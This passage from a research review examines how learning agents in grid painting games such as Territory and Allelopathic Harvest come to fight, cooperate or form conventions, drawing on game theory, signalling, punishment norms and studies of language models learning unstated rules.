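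This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium if winning is what counts, although *Territory Paint Wars* describes it as one between two narrow policies. In the paper's own results, the second agent won about half its games against the first, while an agent moving at random won more than three-quarters. The second agent could therefore have done better by moving at random.

The remedy was to replace the training partner with a random player in 20% of episodes. Across ten runs, the resulting agents won an average of 77.1% of games against a random opponent, with runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%.

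The evidence on the separate faults is weaker. The study claims that all five contributed critically to the first failure, but it tested removing only three of the fixes, in one run each. The win rate fell to 9.6% without the better method for crediting moves and to 12.6% without rescaled inputs, but it was still 87.1% without the reward for winning. It may have stayed high in that run because the corrected lock bonus gave 0.5 points for each new lock, so two locks were worth as much as a win. The bonus also took no points from the opponent, so the training rewards were not zero-sum even though the game was.

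These results come from one small game, but they suggest that researchers studying other games should test an agent against opponents that move at random or do nothing before treating its behaviour as a strategy. An agent that leaves its neighbours' walls alone may not be showing restraint if it can't collect free walls either.

### Following a rival

Even a well-trained agent may do better by following a rival than by looking for new ground. In *Competitive Ant Coverage*, Shats, Amir and Agmon analysed two simple robots that move around a grid and mark the cells they visit. The robots have no memory or map and react only to what they sense. In one version of the game, the first robot to cover a cell keeps it. In the other, the last one does, so a robot can take cells its rival has already covered.

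One robot doesn't know that it has a competitor and follows an efficient route that visits every cell once. The game lasts as many steps as there are cells. If both robots start in the same cell and each cell belongs to the last robot to visit it, the competitor can wait for the first robot to leave and then follow one step behind. The competitor ends up with every cell but one, because the first robot never returns to retake any.

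Winning is harder when the first visit counts, because the competitor must predict where its rival will go and get there first. On some corridor-shaped maps, it can guarantee only a tie, even if it can see everything. A competitor that follows its rival needs less information. If it can tell fresh marks from old ones, it can pick up the rival's trail and guarantee a win on any empty square grid at least 19 cells wide.

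Shats and colleagues also ran 500 games for each strategy on three maps, with random starting positions. They wrote some strategies by hand and trained others with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The table shows how often the competitor won.

| Map | First visit counts, best hand-written strategy | Last visit counts, best hand-written strategy | Last visit counts, trained on own score | Last visit counts, trained on own score minus rival's |
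|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, empty | 87.3% | 99.4% | 70.2% | 99.6% |
| 10 × 10, obstacles | 90.6% | 98.6% | 32.0% | 75.4% |
| 14 × 14, obstacles | 82.8% | 95.3% | 44.0% | 96.2% |

The last two columns show how the choice of reward changes the value of a cell. A robot trained on its own score gains one point from either an empty cell or a rival's cell, just as an agent in Territory gains 0.78 points from either kind of wall. If the reward also subtracts the rival's score, taking a rival's cell is worth two points, because the robot gains one and the rival loses one. Rewarding agents for beating each other therefore gives them an extra reason to overwrite each other's cells.

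Following works so well here partly because the rival never reacts. If both robots waited to follow, neither would cover anything beyond its starting cell. A rival that detected its pursuer could turn round and take its cells back, and the two would then keep repainting the same ground, like Red and Blue on the strip.

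## Why do agents keep overwriting when both would gain by stopping?

Two agents can keep repainting each other's cells even when each is making the best choice available to it. For example, suppose Red and Blue play a smaller game than the strip, with one cell each. A cell earns its owner 1 point per step. At each step, both agents decide at the same time whether to repaint the other's cell, and an agent that repaints loses 0.4 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, each agent starts every step with one cell.

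The rules also have to specify what happens when both agents repaint at the same time. Either the agents swap cells, so each still owns one, or they clash and neither cell gives a reward for that step.

| What the agents do | Points if a clash swaps the cells (Red, Blue) | Points if a clash ruins the cells (Red, Blue) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither repaints | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only Red repaints | 1.6, 0 | 1.6, 0 |
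| Only Blue repaints | 0, 1.6 | 0, 1.6 |
| Both repaint | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.4, −0.4 |

### When attacking always pays

If a clash swaps the cells, Red earns more by repainting, whether or not Blue repaints. It gets 1.6 instead of 1 if Blue doesn't repaint, and 0.6 instead of 0 if Blue does. The same is true for Blue, so both repaint and get 0.6 each, although each would get 1 if neither repainted. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if the agents play only once, mutual repainting is the only equilibrium.

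Repeated play changes this, because the threat of retaliation can keep the peace, as it did on the strip. The policy that both agents followed there is known as grim trigger. In this game, it means leaving the other's cell alone until it attacks, then repainting at every step forever. Peace is worth 1/(1 − γ) points. An attack brings 1.6 points now and 0.6 at every later step. Peace is at least as good when

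1/(1 − γ) ≥ 1.6 + 0.6γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 1 ≥ 1.6 − γ, so the discount factor must be at least 0.6. At 0.5, peace is worth 2 points and attacking is worth 2.2, while at 0.9 peace is worth 10 and attacking is worth 7. The threat is credible because once the fighting has begun, neither agent gains by stopping alone.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, does the same calculation for a common set of payoffs and gets a threshold of 0.5. He concludes that an experimenter who finds fighting at a discount factor of 0.4 and peace at 0.6 has measured the threshold and learned nothing about the learning algorithm. Tit-for-tat, a milder policy that copies the other agent's last move, needs a discount factor of 2/3 in his example because it answers one attack with only one attack. In the repainting game the two thresholds are the same, since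 an attack gains 0.6 points whether or not the other agent attacks too.

The agents in Allelopathic Harvest and Territory had a discount factor of 0.99, so impatience is unlikely to explain their fights, but a lack of memory might. An agent whose policy ignores the past can't retaliate, and Garrido-Merchán notes that such agents can sustain only the equilibria of a single round, which here means mutual repainting. To play grim trigger, an agent only needs to remember whether the other has ever attacked. On a real grid, it can get some of this information from the board, where it can see that its cell has changed colour.

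The threat of retaliation can, however, sustain an unfair truce as well as a fair one. According to the folk theorem, patient enough agents can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each agent more than it could get if the others did all they could to hold it down, which is 0.6 points in this game. Suppose Red attacks every third step, and Blue tolerates this but retaliates forever if Red attacks more often. Red averages 1.2 points per step and Blue about 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.99, Blue does better by accepting this than by starting a permanent fight.

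### When a clash hurts both

If a clash ruins both cells, Red should no longer repaint when Blue does, because repainting loses 0.4 points and holding back earns 0. Red still does better by repainting when Blue holds back, so each agent's best choice is now the opposite of the other's. This game is known as Chicken or Hawk-Dove, where hawks attack and doves give way. It has two lopsided equilibria, in which one agent repaints and earns 1.6 points while the other holds back and earns 0.

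It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent repaints at random with probability p. Repainting then earns 1.6(1 − p) − 0.4p = 1.6 − 2p on average, and holding back earns 1 − p. These are equal when p is 0.6, and each agent then earns 0.4 points on average. Both agents repaint in 36% of steps and both hold back in only 16%. Red and Blue do equally well, but each earns less than half of what it would if both always held back.

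Both agents would score higher on average if repainting carried a larger penalty. If repainting deducted k points, with k between 0 and 1, each agent would repaint with probability 1 − k and have an expected score of k points.

The threat of retaliation can sustain an equal peace here as well, even when the agents are less patient. If Red attacks, Blue can repaint at every step from then on. Red's best reply is to give in and earn nothing, so peace holds when 1/(1 − γ) ≥ 1.6, or γ ≥ 0.375.

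### Whoever was there first

Agents can avoid a fight without the threat of future punishment if they can tell their roles apart. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) uses the Hawk-Dove game to study how animals settle disputes. In the model, winning adds V to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts D. If D is greater than V, animals that treat every contest alike should fight with probability V/D. But one animal has often found the territory first, and a rule such as "fight if you were first, retreat if you came second" is also stable.

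Suppose a territory is worth 1 and an injury subtracts 2 from an animal's payoff. Animals that ignore who came first fight half the time and average 0.25. Under the ownership rule, an animal that comes first in half its contests averages 0.5, because nobody gets hurt. A newcomer that broke the rule by fighting the owner would expect to lose 0.5, so it does better to leave. This holds even if being first doesn't make an animal stronger or the territory more valuable to it.

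On a painted grid, each agent would defend its own cells and leave the others' alone. This rule gives an equal split if the agents start with equal shares. If they race for blank cells instead, each keeps the cells it reaches first, which favours faster agents.

The opposite rule, under which the owner retreats and the newcomer takes over, is also stable. It would end fighting on the grid but not overwriting, since a cell would change hands whenever another agent arrived. In *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) let the number of challengers and the death rate depend on how much the animals fought, but the opposite rule was still stable whenever full respect for owners was. Populations that began by fighting over everything evolved at least partial respect for owners in some conditions and kept fighting in others.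 Fighting persisted when intruders died young and rarely came across other territories. An agent on a fully painted map is in a similar position, because it has no blank cells to go to.

The evidence from animals is mixed. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe a field experiment with speckled wood butterflies, whose males hold sunlit patches of forest floor. The experimenter caught an owner, waited for another male to move in, and released the first. The new owner always won. In later observations, the original owner typically took its patch back after a contest in the air. Leimar and McNamara think owners usually win because they are stronger or have more to gain, which leaves fewer wins for a pure convention to explain.

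### A pecking order among learning agents

Agents that can recognise each other can also base the roles on identity. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents with PPO. In each episode, the six agents formed three random pairs, and each pair played one round of Chicken. Two doves got 0 each and two hawks lost 10 each. A hawk that met a dove got 5, and the dove lost 2. Each agent saw only which opponent it faced.

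The pairs settled into fixed roles, with one agent usually playing hawk and the other dove. Together these roles formed a pecking order. The 300 populations produced 248 different orders, and only 17 of those contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. All the agents used the same algorithm and rules, so an agent's rank depended on chance events in training.

The roles depended on agents recognizing each other. The more often the researchers randomly replaced the identity that an agent saw, the weaker the roles became. The agents also enforced the roles themselves. A subordinate that tried playing hawk usually met another hawk, and both lost 10 points.

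The order could persist even after most of the agents were replaced. Rachum and colleagues replaced four agents in a trained group of six with untrained ones, then checked whether the newcomers developed the same relations to each other as the agents they had replaced. The median match was about 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance. A likely reason is that a newcomer that kept losing to both of the original agents learned to give way in general.

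When the pecking order has no cycles, five of the six agents do better than they would by fighting at random, and the lowest does worse. The top agent averages 5 points per round, the bottom agent loses 2, and the average across all six is 1.5. In the mixed equilibrium, where the agents fight at random, each would lose about 0.8 points per round.

Taking turns at playing hawk would give each of the six agents 1.5 points. They couldn't do this because they couldn't see who had played hawk last time. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues that agents without memory can reach only the equilibria of a single round. For a pair playing Chicken, these are the two lopsided equilibria and the mixed one, which wastes points when both play hawk. The pecking order may therefore reflect what the agents could see more than any general tendency of learners towards inequality.

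In the repainting game, a pair in which one agent dominates earns 1.6 points in total, while a peaceful pair earns 2. Dominance would therefore reduce the total as well as divide it unequally.

### Two good colours and no agreement

Agents can also fail to cooperate when neither has anything to gain by attacking. Suppose painting carries no penalty, and each agent gets 2 points if both cells have its own colour, 1 if both have the other agent's colour, and 0 if the colours differ. At each step, an agent can keep its cell in its own colour or switch it to the other agent's. This is the Bach or Stravinsky game, which Allelopathic Harvest extends to a whole field.

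Matching on red and matching on blue are both equilibria, and both agents do better in either than in a mismatch. But neither gets anything if each keeps its colour and waits for the other to switch, or if both switch at the same step, because they are still mismatched.

The game also has an equilibrium in which both agents choose at random. If Blue keeps its colour with probability q, Red averages 2(1 − q) points by keeping its own colour and q points by switching. These are equal when q is 2/3. When both agents keep their colour with that probability, the colours differ in five steps out of nine on average. Each agent then averages 2/3 of a point per step, less than the 1 point it would get if it always accepted the other's colour and the other knew it.

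A coin toss that both agents could see would solve the problem and give each 1.5 points on average. Without one, the agents have to find an agreement by trial and error. Köster and colleagues compare this to two people learning to row a boat together, who need practice to find a new rhythm when the wind changes. Their agents, which couldn't plan ahead, had the same difficulty.

### Restraint needs a partner that retaliates

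Grim trigger can stop the agents from attacking each other, but independent learners don't start out with it. As long as Blue's behaviour doesn't depend on Red's, Red loses 0.6 points every time it holds back in the Prisoner's Dilemma version. So Red learns to attack, and Blue does too for the same reason. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that unconditional cooperation is usually a dominated strategy, meaning that another policy does at least as well whatever the others do. A learner that pursues only its own reward shouldn't end up cooperating unconditionally.

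One solution is to train selfish agents alongside agents built to retaliate. Tit-for-tat has no obvious equivalent in a grid game, where an attack can take many steps, so Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built agents that learned to reciprocate their partners' behaviour. Selfish agents that trained with them reached better outcomes for the group in games with two and five players.

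*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) calculates how much reciprocity is needed for an agent to gain by holding back. Let r be Blue's probability of holding back after Red holds back, minus its probability of holding back after Red attacks. If Red holds back in one more step, Blue holds back in r more steps on average. Red loses c points each time it holds back and gains b points each time Blue does, so Red comes out ahead only if r is greater than c/b. In the repainting game c is 0.6 and b is 1, so Blue's chance of holding back has to be more than 60 percentage points higher after Red holds back than after Red attacks. If the difference is smaller, every small increase in how often Red holds back lowers Red's reward.

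They then simulated 2,500 agents with c/b at 0.5. Each agent played all the others and repeatedly adjusted its policy in whatever direction raised its average payoff fastest. The agents ended up always attacking when they all learned at the same speed. When their speeds varied widely, they ended up playing generous tit-for-tat, which means they almost always held back after the other agent held back, and sometimes did so even after an attack.

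The agents stopped forgiving attacks early in both cases. When learning speeds varied, though, some slow learners were still holding back at that point if others did, which made holding back worthwhile for the rest.

This suggests that a pair like Red and Blue is unlikely to cooperate. In groups of ten, only some runs reached cooperation. Adding random noise to the learning let a large group with equal speeds cooperate, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (2011) cites studies going back to 1996 in which two learners often ended in mutual defection too.

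As a counterexample, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two Q-learners that remember the last step can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy called Pavlov. Under Pavlov, an agent cooperates if both agents made the same choice last time and defects otherwise. The learners must start with optimistic estimates of what cooperation will earn and must not explore too much.

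The proof also assumes that both players use the same table of estimates, so when one learns to cooperate, the other does too. Independent learners keep separate estimates, so one can learn to cooperate without the other. Pavlov also would not sustain cooperation between Red and Blue, because it punishes an attack with only one step of mutual repainting. The attacker loses 0.4 points in that step, less than the 0.6 it gained by attacking. Pavlov could work only if each repaint deducted more than 0.5 points.

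### Exploration looks like attack

Even agents that have learned to retaliate may have trouble staying at peace. A learner has to explore by sometimes trying actions that look worse in case they turn out better, and in the repainting game that means attacking now and then. If Red and Blue both follow grim trigger and each tries a repaint in 1% of steps, the peace lasts about 50 steps on average and never returns.

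Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, but agents using it still lose points. One stray attack makes them take turns attacking, and each averages 0.8 points per step instead of 1 until another accident breaks the pattern. Garrido-Merchán describes a related problem. When agents get only a noisy signal of what the others did, any rule harsh enough to deter attacks will sometimes punish an innocent partner.

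*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) tests how the amount of exploration affects cooperation in simulations. A little exploration raised cooperation slightly because it helped agents correct early misjudgements. Intermediate rates reduced it markedly because trial moves disrupted stable behaviour. Agents that acted almost entirely at random cooperated about half the time, by chance rather than through learning.

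Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defection degrades the environment that both agents depend on. They found that exploration weakened strong habits of defection, and that an intermediate amount could lead the agents to cooperate from any starting point.

The difference may come from what the agents react to. In the model by Geng and colleagues, an agent's policy depends on the state of the environment and not on the other agent's last move, so an accidental defection can't trigger direct retaliation. Their equations also describe average changes in behaviour, which smooths out single accidents. Exploration is more dangerous when cooperation depends on grim trigger or tit-for-tat, because these strategies retaliate against defections.

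### Credit for restraint arrives late

The threshold of 0.6 assumed that retaliation begins on the very next step. On a grid, the victim may first have to notice the attack and walk back. Suppose the attacker collects 1.6 points per step for n steps before the fighting starts. The same sum as before then gives

γⁿ ≥ 0.6

With a discount factor of 0.99, retaliation has to start within 50 steps to make an attack unprofitable, and with 0.9 it has to start within 4. Geng and colleagues likewise found that exploration made cooperation more valuable only if agents gave enough weight to future rewards.

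Agents may find it hard to learn from a threat of retaliation, even if the retaliation would come soon enough to deter them. The benefit of restraint is not being attacked, and an agent has to connect that with its own restraint dozens of steps earlier. In Territory the signal is also noisy. Dry walls give rewards rarely and at random, so it could take some time for an agent's rewards to reflect whether it had lost or kept a wall.

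The *Territory Paint Wars* agent collapsed without the better method for crediting early moves, which is indirect evidence that delayed credit matters in painting games. But that game was zero-sum, so the agent had to learn to attack well. Learning restraint should be harder, because leaving a tile alone changes nothing that the agent can see, whereas taking one changes the board at once.

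## Can signals or punishment get agents to settle on one arrangement?

When agents would all gain from an agreement but can't settle on one, a shared signal can help by giving them the same cue. Punishment can help when an agent gains by breaking an agreement, because it reduces the reward for doing so. Neither guarantees a fair arrangement.

Researchers have given learning agents three kinds of signal:

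- a visible trace of past behaviour, such as an avatar that takes the colour its agent last planted
- cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and don't commit the sender to anything
- an outside signal that every agent can see and none controls, such as a coin toss

### A coin toss that both agents can see

In Bach or Stravinsky, Red and Blue each prefer a different colour but get nothing if their cells don't match. They could both watch the same coin flip at each step and use it to choose the colour.

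| Coin | What the agents do | Red's points | Blue's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Red keeps its colour, Blue switches | 2 | 1 |
| Tails | Blue keeps its colour, Red switches | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Neither agent gains by ignoring the coin. If Blue keeps its colour on heads, the cells no longer match and Blue gets 0 points instead of 1. Red would lose 2 points by switching. This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium: the agents base their actions on a signal, and none gains by departing from the plan as long as the others follow it. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974.

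A coin also helps in the version of the repainting game where a clash ruins both cells. If the coin decides who attacks and who holds back, the attacker gets 1.6 points and the other agent gets 0, so each averages 0.8, twice the 0.4 they average when they attack at random. But one agent still overwrites the other's cell at every step.

Private instructions can earn agents slightly more points than a public coin. Suppose a device tells both agents to hold back in a quarter of steps and picks one at random to attack in the rest, and each agent sees only its own instruction. When an agent is told to hold back, the other will attack with probability 0.6, so attacking would earn it 0.4 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 points on average. Holding back also earns 0.4 points, so the agent gains nothing by disobeying. Each agent then averages 0.85 points per step. The plan would fail if the agents could see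 each other's instructions, because either would attack whenever the other was told to hold back.

If a clash only swaps the cells, no coin can help in a single round, because repainting pays whatever the coin shows.

### Learning what a meaningless number means

The coin works only if both agents already know which side stands for which colour. Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, show how agents can learn to use a signal that has no meaning at the start. Their agents are radios that compete for a few channels. If two use the same channel at once, both transmissions fail. At each step, all the radios receive the same random number, which could come from a clock or the decimals of a stock price.

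Each radio keeps a table that lists, for every number, either a channel to use or an instruction to stay quiet. It starts with channels chosen at random and follows these rules:

- After a successful transmission, it keeps the entry for that number.
- After a collision, it changes the entry to "quiet" with a fixed probability.
- If the entry is "quiet", it listens to a random channel. If the channel is free, it claims that channel for the next time the number comes up.

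Once every channel has exactly one user for a given number, the radios stop changing their entries for that number. Cigler and Faltings prove that the radios reach this state for every number in a reasonable expected time. They also report that another team implemented the method in a real wireless network, which carried two to three times as much data as with random access.

The shares can still be unequal, because chance decides who wins each number. If two radios with equal chances share one channel and ten numbers, they end up with five numbers each only about a quarter of the time. In about one case in nine, the split is 8 to 2 or worse, and it then stays that way.

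Cigler and Faltings measure fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when all shares are equal and 1/N when one of N agents takes everything. For N radios, C channels and K numbers, they calculate it as

J = CK / (CK + N − C)

Two radios that share one channel get a fairness score of 0.5 with a single number and about 0.91 with ten. With 64 radios on one channel, reaching 0.9 takes 567 numbers. More numbers make the shares fairer, but the radios take longer to settle because they have to resolve each number separately. The shares also became more equal when radios that already held many numbers backed off more readily after a collision.

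All of this assumes that every radio follows the rules. If transmitting carries no penalty, a radio that never backs off can take a channel for every number, and the others do best by staying off that channel. Cigler and Faltings suggest charging for use of the channel to prevent this. Independent learners that pursue their own reward might also learn never to back off.

### A brighter berry

Agents in Allelopathic Harvest have no shared coin flip to coordinate on, but brightness can determine which colour they plant. Köster and colleagues made one berry colour at a time brighter than the rest in a field with four equal groups, and the bright colour spread. They attribute this to the agents' neural networks, which add up visual inputs, so brighter objects have a larger effect.

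They compare the bright berry to a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked Yale students to imagine meeting someone in New York City without having arranged a place. Most chose Grand Central Station, where they would normally have arrived by train.

Brightness breaks the tie between colours, but always in favour of the same group. Making a different colour bright in each episode could spread the advantage, but agents would have to learn a different response for each bright colour. Köster and colleagues didn't test this. Their agents changed conventions only slowly when the majority colour varied between episodes, though nothing on the screen showed which colour had the majority.

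An avatar's colour is another signal, which Köster and colleagues liken to honest signalling in biology because an agent can't look red without planting red. But the colour shows only what the agent did last, and agents can exploit it. In the 2021 experiment, agents recoloured berries just to avoid looking like free-riders. None of the 2020 comparisons removed the colouring, so its effect on the convention is unknown.

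### Why selfish negotiators ignored their messages

A message is easier to fake than a coloured avatar. Suppose Blue announces in Bach or Stravinsky that it will switch to red. If Red believes this and keeps its colour, Blue does best by switching, so the message is credible. A promise not to repaint in the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the repainting game is not credible. Blue gains if Red believes the promise and holds back, but Blue also earns more by breaking it, so Red has no reason to believe it.

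Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested whether agents can learn to use messages when dividing a pool of items. The pool contained up to five each of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent valued the items differently and couldn't see the other's values. The agents took turns for four to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they hadn't agreed by the end.

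The researchers gave the agents a proposal channel, a message channel, or both. An agent used the proposal channel to make an offer that bound it if the other agent accepted. It used the message channel to send a string of symbols that had no meaning at the start. Self-interested agents each earned only the value of their own items, while prosocial agents each earned the combined value of both agents' items. The table shows the combined value as a share of the maximum possible.

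| Agents | No communication | Messages only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Self-interested agents gained nothing from messages. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and it was largely random which agent took all the items. When they could exchange binding proposals, they learned to compromise. Each agent got a similar share, worth more than half the value it placed on the whole pool.

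In one recorded game, the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. The last offer would have given one agent 37 points and the other 35, out of a possible combined total of 77.

Prosocial agents did learn to use messages. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess each agent's hidden values from the messages. It was right 81% of the time for the agent that moved second but only 26% of the time for the agent that moved first, where chance was 20%. The second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

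The prosocial score of 0.99 is weak evidence of fairness because it measures only the total value the agents receive. That total is highest when each item goes to the agent that values it most, even if one agent gets almost nothing.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, gives the standard explanation for why selfish agents don't communicate. A sender whose interests differ from the receiver's may share only information that benefits itself, so the receiver stops paying attention, and the sender then has no reason to send anything useful.

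Cao and colleagues suspect that their agents also lacked a reason to be truthful because they had no memory of earlier games. In repeated play, an agent could punish a partner whose proposals didn't match its messages.

However, separate rewards don't always prevent communication. *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (2017) describes an experiment from 1999 in which four agents at a time had to choose paths without colliding, and each was rewarded only for its own safe passage. The agents had three chances to exchange signals before choosing, and after training they avoided collisions in every combination. A collision was bad for every agent involved, so each had a reason to send useful signals and respond to them.

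Bach or Stravinsky lies between these cases. Red and Blue both want to match, so they have a reason to listen to each other. But each also has a reason to announce its own colour and wait for the other to give way.

Knowing who the partner is can also make an outcome less fair. Cao and colleagues trained a selfish agent with ten partners, only one of which was prosocial. When the selfish agent moved first and used proposals, it got 81% of its maximum possible reward from the prosocial partner without name tags and 96% with them.

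### When zapping gets in the way

A zap can also act as a signal, but only if agents can connect it to what they did. In the 2020 version of Allelopathic Harvest, Köster and colleagues found that one colour took over more completely, on average across several runs, when they disabled zapping.

The experiments didn't isolate the cause. One likely explanation is that agents used zaps to compete for berries. Removing another agent left more berries for the zapper, whatever colour the target had been planting. Agents in rival groups also zapped each other more than agents with the same favourite colour did. If an agent that plants the leading colour is as likely to be zapped as any other, being zapped wastes its time without giving it a reason to keep planting that colour.

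### Rewarding agents for punishing like the group

In 2021, Vinitsky and colleagues tried to turn zapping into useful punishment by making a public record of it. Whenever one agent had another within range, the record included what the first agent saw and whether it fired, and not firing counted as approval.

Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a neural network that sorts its inputs into categories. From a single image, it predicted whether the group would zap the agent in view. The prediction then determined an extra reward:

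- 0.2 points for zapping when the classifier predicted that the group would
- a loss of 0.4 points for zapping when it predicted that the group wouldn't
- nothing for holding fire

The researchers called this design the Classifier Norm Model. An agent learned from the record what others punished, and the extra reward encouraged it to punish the same things. This reward was small compared with the 1 or 2 points from eating a berry. A first hit froze the punished agent for 25 steps and left a mark. A second hit while the mark remained took away 10 points and removed the agent for another 25 steps.

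Across 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the leading colour covered more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more than ordinary independent learners. These earnings include losses from punishment but not the extra reward for zapping.

Agents zapped each other about as often with the classifier as without it, so the improvement came from a change in whom they zapped. With the classifier, they were more likely to zap an agent for free-riding or for planting the second most common colour than for planting the dominant one.

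A small difference in the risk of punishment can outweigh an agent's colour preference. Under the later ripening rule, an agent that prefers green and finds a blue plant in an evenly mixed field earns only about 0.15 more points over the episode by planting green instead of red. If planting red lowers its chance of a 10-point penalty by more than 1.5 percentage points, it does better to plant red.

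The same calculation works for any colour, even blue, which nobody prefers. Vinitsky and colleagues attribute the runs that settled on blue to a bandwagon effect. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, and further punishment reinforces the pattern.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a similar process in human norms, in which each act of punishment discourages the behaviour it targets and sets a precedent for punishing that behaviour again.

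A blue field would end the overwriting and reward all agents equally, but each agent would earn about a third less than if the field alternated between all-red and all-green episodes.

### Which parts of the classifier mattered?

Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the design to see which were necessary. They tested these changes in a version of Clean Up where agents must choose which of two kinds of pollution to clean, so the results may not carry over to the harvest game. Each test used ten runs.

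| Change to the design | Result |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout training | Rewards rose early, then fell quickly |
| Each agent learns only from the zaps it sees | Better than ordinary learners, but worse than with public records |
| The reward and the penalty for zapping are both 0.9 points | Slightly lower rewards, but still better than ordinary learners |

In the normal design, the classifier stopped learning partway through training. The researchers suggest two reasons why this may have helped. Once agents stop free-riding, the record contains few examples of it, so a classifier that keeps learning may no longer recognize free-riding as behavior the group used to punish. Agents may also keep zapping cooperative partners by accident, which could train the classifier to label cooperation as punishable.

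If the group settles on a poor arrangement before the classifier is frozen, the agents keep getting rewards for enforcing that arrangement.

### Two findings that seem to disagree

The 2020 agents agreed more fully without zapping. The 2021 agents agreed more fully when they got an extra reward for zapping in line with the group, though the experiments differed in several ways.

| | 2020 experiment | 2021 experiment |
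|---|---|---|
| Agents and colours | 24 agents, five colours | 16 agents, three colours |
| Effect of a zap | Removal for 200 steps | A freeze for 25 steps, then a 10-point loss and removal after another hit |
| Extra reward for zapping | None | Positive if it matches the group's pattern, negative if not |
| Comparison | Zapping allowed or disabled | Zapping with or without the classifier |
| Larger share for one colour | Without zapping | With the classifier |

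The two results are compatible, because zapping without direction may be worse than no zapping and still improve when the classifier guides it. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't report a run with zapping disabled, so their results can't show whether organised punishment is better than none. They acknowledge that enforcing a norm takes effort, which may not always be worthwhile.

Punishment can also start too early. If only a third of agents plant red, an agent that zaps everyone planting another colour will spend most of its time zapping. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) proposes a solution for simulated agents that trade with each other and are supposed to return part of their output to humans. If enforcers see that agents returned an average of more than 40% in the last round, they refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't follow the full set of rules. Below 40%, they require only that a partner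 returns something. A similar rule in Allelopathic Harvest might punish only free-riders at first, then punish planters of the wrong colour once one colour had a clear lead.

### Announcing which berry to plant

Agents could avoid following each other into planting blue if a public signal showed them which colour to plant. *Altared Environments*, a 2024 preprint, puts such a signal on an "altar" in the middle of the map. An agent that steps on the altar sees the approved colour and keeps it in memory. The idea comes from a theory of law by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, in which an institution publicly classifies behaviour as acceptable or punishable and ordinary members of the group do the punishing.

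The experiment compared three conditions, each with eight agents that preferred red and eight that preferred green. Any agent hit by a zap lost 10 points.

| Condition | What the zapper gets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | No colour took over |
| Hidden rule | 10 points for hitting an agent that isn't red, −10 for hitting a red one | Over 95% of plants one colour |
| Altar showing red | The same as under the hidden rule | Over 95% of plants one colour, and the highest rewards |

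The hidden rule also produced a monoculture, so the altar wasn't necessary for one. The main cause was probably the reward for zapping. A correct zap earned as much as ten ordinary berries, far more than the 0.2 points that the Classifier Norm Model offered. The researchers had also decided in advance which colour to reward, so the agents didn't have to choose one.

The altar seemed to improve enforcement. Agents with an altar made more correct zaps as training went on, while those under the hidden rule mostly stopped zapping. More of the agents with an altar were also red, which suggests less free-riding. The reward comparison excluded points that agents earned or lost by zapping others, so they didn't inflate the result.

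The arrangement still favoured the agents that preferred red. The experiment used only a red altar, but one that alternated between red and green from one episode to the next could work like the coin toss in Bach or Stravinsky, if agents learned to follow whichever colour it showed.

An announcement also has little effect if nobody enforces it. *Normative Modules* tested this in its farming village by varying how the scripted villagers treated the chieftains. In one setting, the villagers ignored the only chieftain and criticised anyone who followed its instructions. In another, they followed just one of several chieftains and punished others according to that chieftain's choices. A language-model agent with a component for tracking norms generally learned to follow the chieftain that the villagers obeyed, and did so more often than an agent without the component.

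### Can newcomers work out the rule?

A convention lasts only if new agents can learn it, and recent language models have difficulty learning conventions. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a model in a small grid world, such as a café, with scripted agents that followed an unstated, deliberately arbitrary rule. The rule might require a zigzag queue or forbid the use of a particular door. Whenever an agent broke the rule, a red cross visible to everyone appeared on it for one step.

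Each model had 200 steps to work out the rule, then had to complete new tasks without breaking it. The best model managed both in 55.3% of test episodes.

The models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving a red cross, but they learned little from the crosses that other agents received. Public punishment was therefore much less useful to them than to the agents Vinitsky and colleagues trained in 2021, which did better with a record of everyone's zaps than with only the zaps they saw. The difference may come from training, since the 2021 agents had a classifier built to learn from that record and many episodes in which to use it, while the language models had to draw their own conclusions in 200 steps. Li and colleagues found that further training did little to help models learn from what happened to others.

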